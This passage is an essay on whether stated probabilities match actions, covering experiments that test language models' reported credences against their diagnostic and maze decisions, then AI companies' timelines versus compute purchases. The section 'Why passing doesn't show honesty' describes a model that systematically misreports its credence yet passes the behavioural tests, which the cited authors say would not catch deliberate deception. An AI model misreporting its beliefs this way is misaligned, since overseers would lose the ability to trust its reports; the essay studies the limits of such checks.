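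With more actions, we have to allow for actions in the middle. A model that can also defer, declining to make a diagnosis, might reasonably defer most often when it is least sure. Let dₐ be how much more an action is worth when the patient is ill than when the patient is healthy. The condition is that

Σ qₐ(p) × dₐ

never falls as p rises, where qₐ(p) is the share of patients rated at p for whom the model takes action a. Here is an invented example, with d set to 0 for a diagnosis of "healthy", 0.5 for deferring and 1 for a diagnosis of "ill":

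| Reported probability | "Healthy" | Defers | "Ill" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0.125 |
| 50% | 30% | 50% | 20% | 0.45 |
| 80% | 5% | 25% | 70% | 0.825 |

Deferring becomes more common and then less common, but the total rises throughout, so this model passes. The observer doesn't need to know the values of d, because a model passes if at least one set of values works, as long as the values are not all the same.

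Yamin and colleagues prove that an observer in this position can test only these two conditions. If a model meets both, some roughly rational agent who held the reported probabilities would produce exactly the same pattern of reports, choices and outcomes. To show that the model doesn't hold those probabilities, an observer would need to know something about its preferences, watch it make a different kind of decision, or examine its internal workings.

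### Four models and four diagnoses

The test covered structural heart disease, diabetes, and the causes of fever and of crying in children. Cases for the first two came from real patient records, and cases for the others came from statistical models built by a pediatrician. The language models tested were GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, with 200 cases for each task and five repetitions of each. The language models kept no memory between conversations, so they couldn't adjust their choices to fit probabilities they had already given, as people might when experimenters ask for their beliefs before a game.

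All 16 pairings of model and task failed the sufficiency test. To see how badly, the researchers predicted each patient's condition from the reported probability alone, then from the probability and the model's choice together, and measured how much the mean squared error fell. In the example of the 200 patients, knowing the choice would cut this error by about 9%.

| Model | Average cut in error from knowing the choice | Tasks with strict monotonicity, out of four |
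|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 5% | 2 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6% | 2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5% | 3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15% | 2 |

The results behind these averages vary a lot. Knowing the choice reduced the error by about 30% for Llama on diabetes and by 22% for DeepSeek on heart disease, but it didn't help at all in several other pairings. Adjusting the reported probabilities to match how often patients were actually ill didn't remove the failures, so poor calibration alone doesn't explain them.

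Monotonicity held up better. In nine pairings, the total rose clearly from each group of patients to the next as the reported probability increased. In six, the data were also compatible with no rise between some neighbouring groups. Only Llama on fever clearly violated the condition, and by a small amount. The six are weaker evidence of consistency, because a model that reported random numbers and treated half its patients at random would never show a fall either. It would also pass the sufficiency test, since its choices would contain no information missing from its reports. Better evidence would be choices that change with the reports, which none of the four models clearly showed on diabetes.

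Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the reported probabilities were consistent with one another. Suppose a model gives a patient a 30% chance of being ill and a 50% chance of being a smoker, but estimates the chance of illness at 50% if the patient smokes and 20% if not. The estimates for smokers and non-smokers imply a 35% chance of illness overall, not 30%. The models made errors like this much more often than a standard statistical method trained on the true frequencies, and good results on the decision tests didn't guarantee consistent probabilities. An agent, like a person, can act on a credence that conflicts with its other credences.

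### Why passing doesn't show honesty

A model might treat patients whenever its credence that they are ill is above 50%, but always report half that credence. It would then treat every patient for whom it reports more than 25%. Its reports leave nothing out, because anyone who knew about the halving could double them to recover the real credence. It also treats more patients as the reported number rises, so it passes both tests. An honest agent would make the same choices if it believed the reported numbers and thought that missing an illness was three times as bad as treating a healthy patient.

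Comparing the reports with outcomes might show that about 60% of the patients the model rated at 30% were ill. But an honest model with poor judgment could produce the same figures. The forecaster's bets raised the same problem. If we don't know what an agent wants, we can test whether its reports lose information, but not whether they are all too low. Yamin and colleagues say their tests wouldn't rule out deliberate deception by a sufficiently sophisticated agent.

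### One belief behind sixteen answers

That experiment relied on a single question to measure a model's belief. But language models, like people, often give different answers when asked the same question twice. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) therefore treats the belief as hidden and each answer as an imperfect measure of it, much as each exam question is an imperfect measure of a student's knowledge.

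Nine models answered 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas. Three of the questions were about how likely something was, and the other 13 required a decision. In the first area, the models judged whether patients in a US health survey had chronic kidney disease. In the second, they read transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which most players try to identify a secret enemy among them, and judged whether a given player was the enemy. In the third, they predicted which of two groups would score higher in a social science experiment.

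Twelve of the decisions came in matching sets of three. For example, a model might have to recommend a kidney test

- if the probability of disease was at least 20%, or
- on the understanding that missing the disease was four times as bad as a needless test.

Or it might have to accept or decline a bet that gained four points if the patient had the disease and lost one point otherwise. In all three versions, someone who wants to maximize expected points should say yes if they think the probability of disease is above 20%.

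Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For each decision, they supposed that

log odds of saying yes = α + β × log odds of z

with β above zero, so that a higher z always makes a yes more likely. After fitting α and β for each question, they estimated z in new cases from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

This worked well for the most capable models. When a model had answered a question differently in two cases, the predictions put the cases in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Weaker models did much worse. Allowing two hidden numbers instead of one didn't improve the predictions. For the best models, the answer to "how probable is it?" alone had over 90% of the predictive power of all the answers combined. That is a good reason to take such a model's stated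 probability seriously as a guide to what it will recommend.

A model may hold a stated credence even when it turns down a bet which that credence favors. For example, a model might report 60% but turn down a bet at two to one, which is worth taking above 33%. If it turns down these bets whenever it reports less than 65% and takes them whenever it reports more, its reports perfectly predict its choices. It then has a belief that affects what it does, and an unusually high threshold for betting. Smolin and Wilder found similar patterns in weaker models, which often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to make an equivalent decision described another way. This difference largely disappeared in the strongest models. Smolin and Wilder leave open whether it was a mistake, since a dislike of risk could have the same effect.

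Another of their experiments suggests that a model can fail the sufficiency test without hiding anything. They had two models reason about a case five separate times, then asked for a probability five times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. So a model may reach 50% when asked for a number and 70% when asked for a decision. Its decision would then add information to its reported probability, because the two came from separate reasoning.

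Noise may account for some of the information missing from the reports in the earlier experiment. When Smolin and Wilder used the z inferred from all 16 answers, the decisions of the most capable models added little information about the truth beyond z. But z was inferred partly from those decisions, and the models and tasks differed from the earlier ones, so we can't tell how much of the missing information was due to noise.

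### A belief–action gap in a maze

All of these were one-off questions. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied a model, gpt-oss-20b, that had to act repeatedly. The model moved around a small grid drawn in text, where it had to pick up a key, go through a locked door and reach a goal. It made 3,194 moves in 200 attempts.

Instead of asking the model where it was, they used probes. A probe is a small program trained to read a particular fact from the activity inside a model, in this case the model's position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. They estimated how much the model valued each position from the moves it made. The belief–action gap is then

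R = expected value of the best move – expected value of the move it made

with both expectations calculated from the belief that the probes had read. If the best move is worth 1.0 on that belief and the model makes one worth 0.6, the gap is 0.4. A model that is wrong about where it is can still have a gap of zero, as long as its move makes sense given where it thinks it is.

The average gap was 0.467 when the researchers forced the model to move without reasoning first, and 0.268 after it had reasoned. The probes' top prediction of the model's location was also less accurate after reasoning, falling from 35% correct to 13%. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions fit beliefs better without making the beliefs more precise.

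I am not sure the figures show that. When a belief is spread over many positions, the four possible moves tend to be about equally good on average, so any move will look close to the best. A vaguer belief would therefore shrink the gap even if the model chose no more sensibly. Consistent with this, the gap before reasoning was smaller, at 0.316, for positions the probes had not seen in training, where the beliefs they read were vaguest. The two gaps also use different scales, because the model's values were estimated separately before and after reasoning. Those values predicted only 29% of the model's moves before reasoning and 45% after, compared with 25% for random guessing.

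Their other evidence doesn't rely on this calculation. In three cases they describe, the model correctly answered that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. They also tracked the model's preferred move as it reasoned. In the decisions where they had also asked the model about its surroundings, its preferred move changed 682 times, but in only 14 of those changes any of its answers about its current situation went from right to wrong or wrong to right. Adding one sentence that recommended its second choice usually made it switch. So in this maze, what the model could report about its position often had little to do with what it did next, though a test of one small model in one maze doesn't show how common this is.

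### Whether a language model has credences at all

Herrmann and Levinstein argue that training a language model to predict the next word doesn't show that it lacks beliefs, because what a system was trained to do is different from how it does it. Evolution selected our ancestors for having descendants, and they managed that partly by getting a good deal right about their surroundings. Tracking what is true could likewise help a model predict text.

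Philosophers disagree about what would settle whether models really have credences. Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, whom Smolin and Wilder quote, are interpretivists, so they think a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it predicts its actions well. By that standard, the strongest models in the 16-question experiment have something very like credences, at least about yes-or-no questions. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) stress that interpretivism is not a claim about consciousness, and that according to it even very simple creatures could have beliefs.

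That standard may count too many things as having beliefs. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses the worry that a thermometer would qualify, since we can predict its reading by supposing that it believes the room is at 20 degrees and wants to say so. Daniel Dennett's answer was that talk of belief has to explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or a tool would. The thermometer fails this test because the expansion of mercury fully explains its reading. There is a better case for attributing beliefs to the stronger language models. Smolin and Wilder fitted their equation to decisions from two of the areas, presented in two of the ways, and could still predict the best models' choices in the third area, presented in the third way. It would be hard to get those predictions from a description of the hardware, or from knowing only that the system predicts text.

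Herrmann and Levinstein want more than prediction. Writing in 2024, they doubted that anyone could find stable beliefs in a model from its behaviour alone, and proposed looking inside it for a representation of truth that meets four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | It is mostly right on questions where the model should know the answer |
| Coherence | It respects logic and probability, and doesn't change when someone rewords a sentence |
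| Uniformity | It works in the same way across subjects |
| Use | The model relies on it when producing its answers |

Herrmann and Levinstein don't claim that any model meets all four. One set of probes had seemed to identify, from a model's internal activity, which sentences the model treated as true. The training sentences contained no negations, and when Herrmann and Levinstein added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%. The probes had evidently detected a feature that merely correlated with truth in the original sentences.

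Failures like this are one reason to check anything found inside a model against its behaviour, as *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* urges in its philosophical critique of reading beliefs from internal states. Another reason is that being able to read something inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. Okcu and colleagues could read quite accurately, from one place in their model, how decided it was about its next move. But when they pushed the activity there towards a particular move, the model made that move 3.6% of the time, no more often than after a random push.

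I think the behavioural evidence now partly answers the doubt from 2024, because the strongest models' answers are more consistent than Herrmann and Levinstein expected. It doesn't settle whether a credence belongs to the model or to a single conversation. In a comment on the blog pauldfr, Goldstein argued that we shouldn't look for one set of beliefs for a whole model, because each conversation is its own agent. The finding that half the variation in answers depended on earlier reasoning partly supports him, although conversations with the same model still tended to agree. If he is right, a probability stated in one conversation and a choice made in another are more like one twin's words and the other's actions, and a mismatch between them would not be hypocrisy.

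### Whether plans move when forecasts do

Yamin and colleagues needed about a thousand choices of the same kind from each model on each task, each made with no memory of the others, and they needed to know how each case turned out. A person with an AI timeline can't take this test, because she decides about her pension only a few times in her life, remembers her earlier decisions, and is forecasting an event that will happen at most once. Doctors, or people who bet on hundreds of forecasting questions, could take something close to the full test.

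A weaker form of the monotonicity test compares a forecaster with her own past. Forecasters often revise their numbers, and we can check whether their plans move in the same direction. As with changes in her betting odds, we don't need to know what she wants, only that it hasn't changed much between forecasts. By his own account, Jeff Kaufman passes, because he gave away more and decided to save less for retirement as he came to think large changes were more likely. The parent who put off a second child when their timelines shortened also passes.

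A plan is a useful test only if the revision ought to change it. A matched pension made sense for the 35-year-old forecaster at almost any credence, so we learn nothing from her leaving it alone after a revision. Suppose instead that she is about to start a six-year degree, which she thinks worthwhile only if she has at least a 40% chance of graduating before AI can do the work it trains her for. In January she gives transformative AI a 45% chance of arriving before she graduates. That leaves a 55% chance that she finishes first, so she enrols. By November she has raised her credence to 75%, which leaves only 25%, and she should reconsider. If she had raised it only to 55%, she could sensibly have carried on, because she would still have had a 45% chance.

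We shouldn't expect her to respond at once or in full, since Vanguard's clients didn't. It is fairer to wait until she next reviews a plan and see which way she changes it.

People's plans also change for reasons other than a revised forecast. They give more away as they get richer, and sign longer leases once they have children. One check is to compare the person with someone similar who didn't revise their forecast. Another is to see whether her plans follow her forecast in both directions. Most of the forecasters who changed their dates during 2025 moved them later, then moved them earlier in 2026. If one of them became more willing to commit to long projects in the first year and less willing in the second, rising income or age would not easily explain it. Private plans are better evidence than public ones, because a person who only professes a short timeline could still adjust the parts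 of her life that other people see.

Passing this test doesn't show that her number is right, just as it didn't for the model that halved its credence. Suppose she says 50% and plans as if it were 5%, then says 67% and plans as if it were about 10%. The odds have doubled both times, so her plans have tracked her forecast, but she is still planning for a much smaller chance than she states. She has shown that the forecast is connected to whatever guides her plans. Someone who was only repeating what her colleagues say would have no reason to change her lease when they changed their numbers.

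Later forecasts may be able to stand in for outcomes in the sufficiency test. Suppose everyone in a group says 50% today, but some have already rearranged their lives. If a year later those people tend to say 60% and the others 40%, their actions revealed something that their original forecasts left out. This inference needs care, because rearranging your life can itself change your mind. A person who takes a job in AI safety, for example, will spend the next year among people with short timelines.

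Failing the weaker test would be most telling when someone's forecast has changed a lot and she has since had to make new plans. If her median moves from 2032 to 2028 and she then renews a long lease, enrols in the degree and keeps her savings plan, all on the terms she would have chosen before, the new forecast doesn't seem to have affected her decisions. The critic still has to rule out that those terms were best for her under both forecasts.

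## Companies whose leaders profess short timelines

A person with a short timeline may go years without making a plan that her forecast should affect, but an AI company makes such a plan every year when it decides how much computing capacity to reserve. If its leaders expect AI to match the best human experts by 2028, they seem to have strong reason to buy as much capacity as they can get.

In a company, one person may state the forecast while other people set the budget. Anthropic has officially predicted powerful AI by early 2027. Its head, Dario Amodei, has given his own forecast in interviews, and the people who approve the company's purchases may have used different figures. Anyone who compares the forecast with the spending needs to know whose credence they are testing.

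### What it is for a company to believe something

The philosopher Anthony Quinton thought that a group believes whatever all or most of its members believe. This leaves open which members of a company count. *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief* points out that the people who work in a local Apple shop are part of Apple but don't decide what Apple believes. A few people at the top do, and philosophers call them the operative members. If most of Anthropic's operative members expect powerful AI soon, then on this version of Quinton's view Anthropic expects it too. A cautious budget would then show at most that the company has failed to act on its belief.

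Margaret Gilbert argued that a group believes something when its members have openly committed themselves to treating it as the group's view, and that their private beliefs are neither necessary nor sufficient. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the example of a philosophy department in which everyone privately thinks eating meat is immoral, but nobody says so for fear of the others' reaction. It would be odd to say the department believes that eating meat is immoral. A committee can also settle on a compromise that none of its members believes. On this account, a founder's hunch would be the company's belief only if its leaders had jointly adopted it.

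Jennifer Lackey objects that, on this account, some corporate lies don't count as lies. Her example, published on Oxford University Press's blog, is a slightly fictionalized version of the tobacco company Philip Morris. All the directors believe that smoking is addictive and linked to lung cancer. Because of the money at stake, they jointly accept the opposite as the company's official position and print it in their advertisements. On Gilbert's account the company believes its advertisements, so it isn't lying, which seems absurd. For a company to believe a claim, Lackey instead requires that a significant share of its operative members believe it, and that their reasons don't seriously conflict when put together.

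Shokri (2025), in *Group Belief*, thinks Gilbert has confused believing something with accepting it for a purpose. For example, two chess players who need a second white queen may agree to treat a captured black one as white for the rest of the game, though neither believes it is white.

Many budget assumptions are chosen because they are safe to plan around, not because they are likely. A finance team may plan for tenfold growth because the company could survive if that figure were wrong, even if nobody thinks it the most likely one. A cautious budget therefore doesn't state what the company expects, and neither would a short timeline that its directors had adopted to please investors.

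Christian List and Philip Pettit treat an organised group as an agent with its own beliefs and goals. In *Five elements of group agency* (2023), Pettit explains that the members authorise a person or procedure to speak for the group, and then act as that person or procedure directs. An authorised announcement of a belief creates the group's belief rather than reporting one it already held. So if Anthropic's official prediction and its budget conflict, the company can't say it was mistaken about what it believed, though it can say it has since changed its mind. What Amodei says on a podcast counts as Anthropic's view only if he has the authority to speak for the company on that subject. Pettit suggests that in a company where the founder decides everything, the real agent may be the founder, with other people carrying out his plans. The company's purchases would then test the founder's own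 credence.

A forecast and a budget can also come apart when everyone is sincere. Suppose three directors vote on whether powerful AI will arrive by 2028, whether customers will pay for it within a year of its arrival, and whether both will happen:

| | Powerful AI by 2028 | Customers pay within a year | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | No | No |
| Director B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
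| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A board may announce a short timeline for AI and then turn down an order that would pay only if the AI arrived by then and the customer paid promptly, even though each director voted honestly and consistently. Pettit calls this problem the discursive dilemma, and thinks the group has to revise one of its votes to act as a single agent. If the directors gave probabilities instead, they might have nothing to revise, because a 60% chance of the AI and a 60% chance of prompt payment if it comes leave only a 36% chance of both.

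Pettigrew (2022), in *Believing is said of groups in many ways*, applies the interpretivist view of belief to groups. Perhaps nobody at a university thinks that women's labour is worth less than men's, but its pay and promotions may be easiest to explain by saying that the university believes it. On this view, we would infer Anthropic's timeline from its behaviour, including its spending. Pettigrew distinguishes so many senses of group belief that he recommends giving up the term. A critic can follow his advice by asking separately what Amodei expects, what Anthropic has officially predicted, and what the people who approved a purchase assumed. Amodei is convenient to start with because he both states a forecast and defends the purchases.

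### Why Anthropic did not buy more

In February 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei about this directly. Amodei said he was 95% to 99% sure that within ten years there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center", his phrase for AI with the abilities of a great many Nobel Prize winners. He also had a hunch, at about 50/50, that it would come within one to three years. Patel replied that anyone who believed this should want the biggest data centre available, and that Anthropic's more careful buying seemed to suit someone with a longer timeline.

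Amodei answered that he was less sure about the revenue than about the technology. Trillions of dollars might start to come in one year after the geniuses arrived, or two, or conceivably five, but Anthropic has to reserve data centres a year or two ahead. At the start of 2026 it was earning revenue at a rate of about $10 billion a year, and that rate had been growing tenfold each year. Two more years of such growth would bring it to $1 trillion at the end of 2027, enough to justify committing to $1 trillion of computing a year. If revenue grew fivefold a year instead, it would reach only $250 billion, and if the second tenfold rise came a year late, it would be $100 billion. Amodei said that a company that was off by only a year would destroy itself, and he thought that after a $1 trillion commitment even $800 billion of revenue would leave Anthropic bankrupt.

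We can check this reasoning with invented figures. Suppose a large order gains 100 if demand comes on time and loses 200 if it comes late, while a modest order gains 30 either way. If c is the credence that demand will come on time, the large order is better when

100c – 200(1 – c) > 30

so c must be above about 77%. This is a credence in customers paying by a certain date, which takes more than the AI arriving by then. At 50/50 on the AI, Amodei should choose the modest order even if he is certain that customers would pay at once. If he gave 90% to the AI arriving in time and 60% to prompt payment, c would be 54%, which is still too low.

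On these figures, someone with a c of 5% would also choose the modest order. Patel came close to saying this when he told Amodei that his view seemed compatible with trillions of dollars of value being ten years away. Amodei denied that this was his view. He may well have been sincere, but the modest order can't confirm that.

### What the large order would be worth

The threshold of 77% depends on the invented payoffs. With the modest order still gaining 30, it changes as follows:

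| Gain from the large order if demand is on time | Loss if demand is late | Credence needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 53% |
| 100 | 200 | 77% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 200 | 19% |

Amodei and Patel disagreed mainly about how much a company would gain from more computing. Patel said he would buy $5 trillion of computing to run a real country of geniuses. He argued that if existing companies were slow to hire the geniuses, they could start their own companies or work on improving AI. His view matches the bottom row of the table, where a modest order from someone with a credence of 50% would be hard to excuse. Amodei doubted that buying $1 trillion of computing a year would bring much more than buying $300 billion. Patel said the difference would be large if a competitor had the $1 trillion of computing.

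Amodei was relying partly on the diminishing returns to AI research, where each extra dollar buys less progress than the last. Patel thought another genius might still be worth a lot. A critic has to work out what Amodei thinks the extra computing would be worth before saying that the order contradicts his forecast. Similarly, a critic of the forecaster's bets has to work out what a dollar would be worth to her after AI arrives.

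The loss from ordering too much capacity varies between companies. Fortune (2026) contrasted Anthropic's caution with the hundreds of billions of dollars a year that the largest data-centre owners were committing. Several of them have other profitable businesses and could survive a mistake that would ruin Anthropic, so their larger orders needn't reflect a higher credence. A company with spare capacity might rent it out, but it would struggle to find a tenant if demand were late everywhere and not just among its own customers.

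Patel also asked why Anthropic had told investors that it planned to make a profit from 2028, possibly the year the geniuses would arrive, instead of reinvesting the money. Amodei replied with a simplified example. A company pays $100 billion for computing and uses half of it to serve customers, who pay $150 billion. The other half goes to research, and the company makes $50 billion. If demand is higher than the company expected, customers take capacity away from research and profits rise. On this account, a profit can mean that the company underestimated demand. Patel objected that a company expecting enormous returns from research could give it more than half the computing. Amodei thought that raising research's share from 50% to 70% would produce only a slightly better model.

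### The shortage of 2026

In May, Amodei told a conference of developers that Anthropic had been short of computing power because it had grown too fast. VentureBeat quotes him: "We tried to plan very well for a world of 10x growth per year." But in the first quarter, revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of 80 times. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had partnered with a rival, Elon Musk, because of the shortage and was renting his data centre.

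An annualised growth rate of 80 times means revenue roughly tripled in three months, since tripling every quarter for a year multiplies revenue by 81. This fits a rise from the $10 billion Amodei gave for the start of the year to the $30 billion VentureBeat reported. Tenfold annual growth would have taken Anthropic to about $18 billion by the end of the quarter.

With hindsight, buying more computing capacity would have been profitable. In the invented example, this is the case where demand came on time and the modest order earned 30 when the large one would have earned 100. But the modest order was still the right choice for someone with a credence of 54%, and we can't infer Amodei's credence from the result. Since data centres take a year or two to arrange, the shortage in early 2026 probably resulted mostly from earlier decisions, not from the order for 2027 that he defended in February.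 Demand also surged before any country of geniuses existed. A sceptic about powerful AI who foresaw the popularity of Anthropic's existing products would also have bought more.

Amodei's two accounts may conflict. In February he said that what Anthropic had bought "won't capture the full 10x a year", but in May he said it had planned for ten times. He may have meant capacity for different years. If he meant the same year, Anthropic would have run short even if it had grown only as much as it planned. Developers who had put up with the shortage would probably rather hear that an unforeseeable surge caused it, which is a reason to rely more on the February account, where he was explaining the purchase in detail.

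A company that thinks bankruptcy is much worse than turning customers away may place a large order for compute only if it is more than 77% confident that demand will be high. It will then run short quite often. So even if Anthropic ran short every year, that would not be enough to show that it was underestimating demand, or acting on a lower credence than its leaders state. A critic would have to find shortages more frequent than this caution explains.

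### OpenAI's target for March 2028

OpenAI has much larger spending plans and dated targets. The Decoder reports that in 2025 Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, set out a plan for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully autonomous AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had reached the first target.

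A company can sensibly aim for something it doesn't expect to achieve. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* quotes OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, admitting that the company might "totally fail". If he thought the chance of success by March 2028 was 30%, the target could still be worth setting so that thousands of people know what to work on, and his conduct should fit a 30% chance. It is a mistake to treat the target as a median forecast and criticize OpenAI for not acting as if success were likely.

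OpenAI's plan for $1.4 trillion of computing looks like the large order that Anthropic declined. *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch* (Roytburg, 2025) had already reported Altman saying that OpenAI would spend trillions on data centres. Bloomberg's *The Former Academic Guiding OpenAI’s Trillion-Dollar AI Buildout* (March 2026) described Sachin Katti, a recently hired executive whose job was partly to make this happen. But a company can announce a plan without committing to pay for it, so the $1.4 trillion is evidence of OpenAI's beliefs only to the extent that OpenAI would have to pay it even after changing its mind.

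Even a binding order can make the company's credence look higher than it is if other people would bear much of the loss. Suppose OpenAI's lenders and suppliers would absorb 150 of the 200 that the large order could lose. OpenAI would then lose only 50, and the credence it needs to justify the order falls from 77% to 53%. The computing would also be useful without an autonomous researcher, since hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT. An order this large is good evidence that OpenAI expects demand for AI to keep growing fast, but much weaker evidence that it expects an autonomous researcher by March 2028.

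OpenAI's consumer products seem to conflict with its short timelines, but it could have reason to build them even if it expected to automate research soon. According to The Decoder, Altman named products as one of the company's three pillars, alongside research and infrastructure, and its plans include a web browser called Atlas and future devices. Amodei said that any AI company that spent all its computing on research would have no revenue, so it couldn't raise money or buy computing for the following year. If a browser cost 100 to build and earned 60 a year, it would pay for itself in 20 months, so OpenAI would build it whether it expected to automate research in 2028 or 2040. A device that earned nothing until 2030 would be a little harder to explain, but OpenAI might expect people to keep buying devices after AI had automated research.

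### Reasons to overstate and understate

Sceptics often dismiss these forecasts as marketing, and the companies do have a motive. The Information describes AI that can do research and improve itself as a long-standing "holy grail" for companies like OpenAI, so a date for it would appeal to investors. Short timelines also help to recruit researchers who want to be there when it happens. They can also get governments' attention, as the head of Google DeepMind has acknowledged of some of his own urgent language.

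Companies have a motive to announce short timelines whether or not their leaders believe in them, so an announcement is weak evidence of what the leaders think. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of AI companies whose leaders believed in a short timeline would announce one, and so would 60% of the others. An announcement would then multiply the odds that the leaders believe it by only 1.5. Sceptics go too far if they treat the motive as proof that the forecast is insincere, since a sincere company has the same motive.

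People who expect powerful AI soon are more likely to start AI companies, so belief and commercial interest will often go together. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it paid too little attention to safety. He had no company of his own to promote at the time. The article also reports that he admits Anthropic now struggles to balance its mission with commercial pressure. This is a reason to give more weight to what he said and did earlier than to what he says while raising money.

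Companies also have motives to state longer timelines. A company may not want to alarm regulators, or customers whose staff fear for their jobs, and it can get into legal trouble by promising investors revenue that never comes. A statement is the best evidence of what the speaker believes when it goes against their interest at the time. If a company trying to raise money volunteered that its timeline had lengthened by three years, we should probably believe it. Amodei's remark that revenue might lag by up to five years seems to go against his interest, because investors wouldn't like hearing it. But he also had a motive to say it, because he was explaining why Anthropic hadn't bought more compute.

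Internal documents would help to separate these cases. In Lackey's tobacco example, we know the company is lying because we know what the directors believed in private. If an AI company told the public to expect powerful AI by 2028 but told its board in internal papers that this was very unlikely, the marketing charge would be right. Plans for slower growth wouldn't prove it, because such plans may only be a precaution against ruin.

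### Purchases and refusals that would be evidence

An order is most informative about a company's timeline if the company must pay with its own money and would lose heavily unless powerful AI came by a certain date. Turning away paying customers to free computing for automated research would also be informative, particularly during a shortage, when the company can see how much revenue it is giving up. Some rivals might do the same just to have a better model next year, so the evidence is stronger if the company gives up more revenue than a better model could earn back.

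Refusing long commitments can also be evidence that a company's leaders believe their forecast. Suppose a company says that AI will do nearly all its research by the end of 2028. In 2027 it can hire experienced researchers, who are useful at once, or start a four-year training scheme for beginners, who become useful in 2031. If it starts the scheme on the same scale as before, its managers don't seem to be using the forecast. A critic should check that the scheme has no other purpose, such as training people to supervise the AI.

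As with individuals, it helps to check whether a company's plans change when its forecast does. Anthropic's deal with Musk is poor evidence that they do, because any company with more customers than it could serve would have looked for more capacity. Better evidence would be a company delaying its orders for capacity by a year after its leaders' timelines lengthened, while its sales were still rising as expected.

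Amodei told Patel that he found it hard to see how there wouldn't be trillions of dollars in AI revenue before 2030, a claim that could eventually provide a harder test of whether he believes his own forecast. If it means a credence of 90%, it is well above the 77% needed for the large order to pay off in the invented example. He was talking about the whole industry, so Anthropic's orders should be in proportion to the share of that revenue he expects it to win. Since capacity takes a year or two to arrange, Anthropic will have to place those orders by about 2028. If he hasn't changed his forecast by then and Anthropic is still buying as though the revenue might well not come, uncertainty about how quickly customers will pay will no longer be a good explanation for the mismatch.

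## How to explain a mismatch and reach a verdict

If Amodei repeats his forecast in 2028 and Anthropic is still buying computing power cautiously, critics will probably say he never believed it. They might be right, but people also fail to act on probabilities they hold. Rowbottom, who thinks credences can shift, says it would be lazy to assume all such cases have the same explanation.

Suppose a critic knows which event a forecaster meant, has worked out what someone with her credence and ordinary wants would do, and finds her doing something else. There are at least seven possible explanations:

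| Explanation | What would favour it |
|---|---|
| She has unusual wants | The same wants show in choices that have nothing to do with AI |
| Her credence is lower than the one she states | Her choices about money, work and family all fit the same lower number |
| Habit or weakness of will | She changes her plans once it takes little effort, or is annoyed with herself when someone points out the mismatch |
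| Outside constraints | She acts on her forecast wherever she is free to, and elsewhere as soon as the constraint goes |
| Her credence varies with context | She gives a lower number at the bank than at a conference, even when nobody else will hear it |
| She is professing it | She states it to people whose approval she wants, but gives or acts on another number in private |
| She has no settled credence | She gives different numbers within minutes, and her choices err in both directions |

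A constraint can explain much of a mismatch between what people say they believe and what they do. *Climate scientists fly more than other researchers, first global study suggests* (2020) reports on research by Lorraine Whitmarsh and colleagues. Climate scientists' work takes them to conferences and field sites, which is a likelier reason for their flying than doubt that it warms the planet. A critic could look instead at how they heat their homes, which their employers don't control.

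Professing is easiest to spot when a person's audience changes. Center for Mind and Culture's *The rise of religious ritual* describes how affirming a religious group's beliefs became a signal of loyalty to the group. An employee of an AI company might affirm a short AI timeline for the same reason. If so, we would expect her stated credence to follow her colleagues' and to drift away from theirs after she leaves. But a person may also say less in one setting than in another without changing her credence. Rowbottom suggests that how high a credence someone needs before she flatly asserts something may depend on what is at stake. Someone with a credence of 60% that AI will arrive by 2030 might tell a seminar that it will and tell her bank that she doesn't know. A critic should therefore ask for her credence in both settings.

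A person's reaction when the date passes can also be informative. The professor who gave a 99% chance of extinction within about ten years should be astonished to be alive in the eleventh. He should look hard for his mistake, or for a reason to move the date, as Camping's followers did within hours. If he shrugs, he was probably exaggerating. The forecaster who says 50% should be no more surprised to reach the end of 2030 than to see a coin land tails, so we would learn nothing from her calm.

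### Habit and weakness of will

Weakness of will, which Aristotle called *akrasia*, is acting against your own judgment of what is best to do. Habit is different because the person may not have made any judgment. Ben, Schwitzgebel's forgetful driver, might smack himself on the forehead when he sees the closed bridge. If a forecaster looks at her pension and says "I should have changed that years ago", her similar reaction suggests that her mismatch also comes from habit.

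Weakness of will usually leads people to choose whatever is easier or more pleasant now, so it can explain why someone who expects AI to take her job hasn't saved enough. It can hardly explain why someone who expects to die within ten years keeps saving, because saving leaves him less money to enjoy now. Habit can explain his saving, since a deduction from his salary continues until he stops it.

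Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject such an excuse if accepting it would make the generalization useless. If we accept "she has been busy" as an excuse for ten years of a forecaster's decisions, saying that she believes her forecast no longer helps us predict what she will do.

### How much one mismatch proves

Bayes' rule shows how far a piece of evidence should move us between explanations. With two explanations, it is simplest to use odds:

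odds after = odds before × (chance of the evidence if she is sincere / chance of the evidence if she is not)

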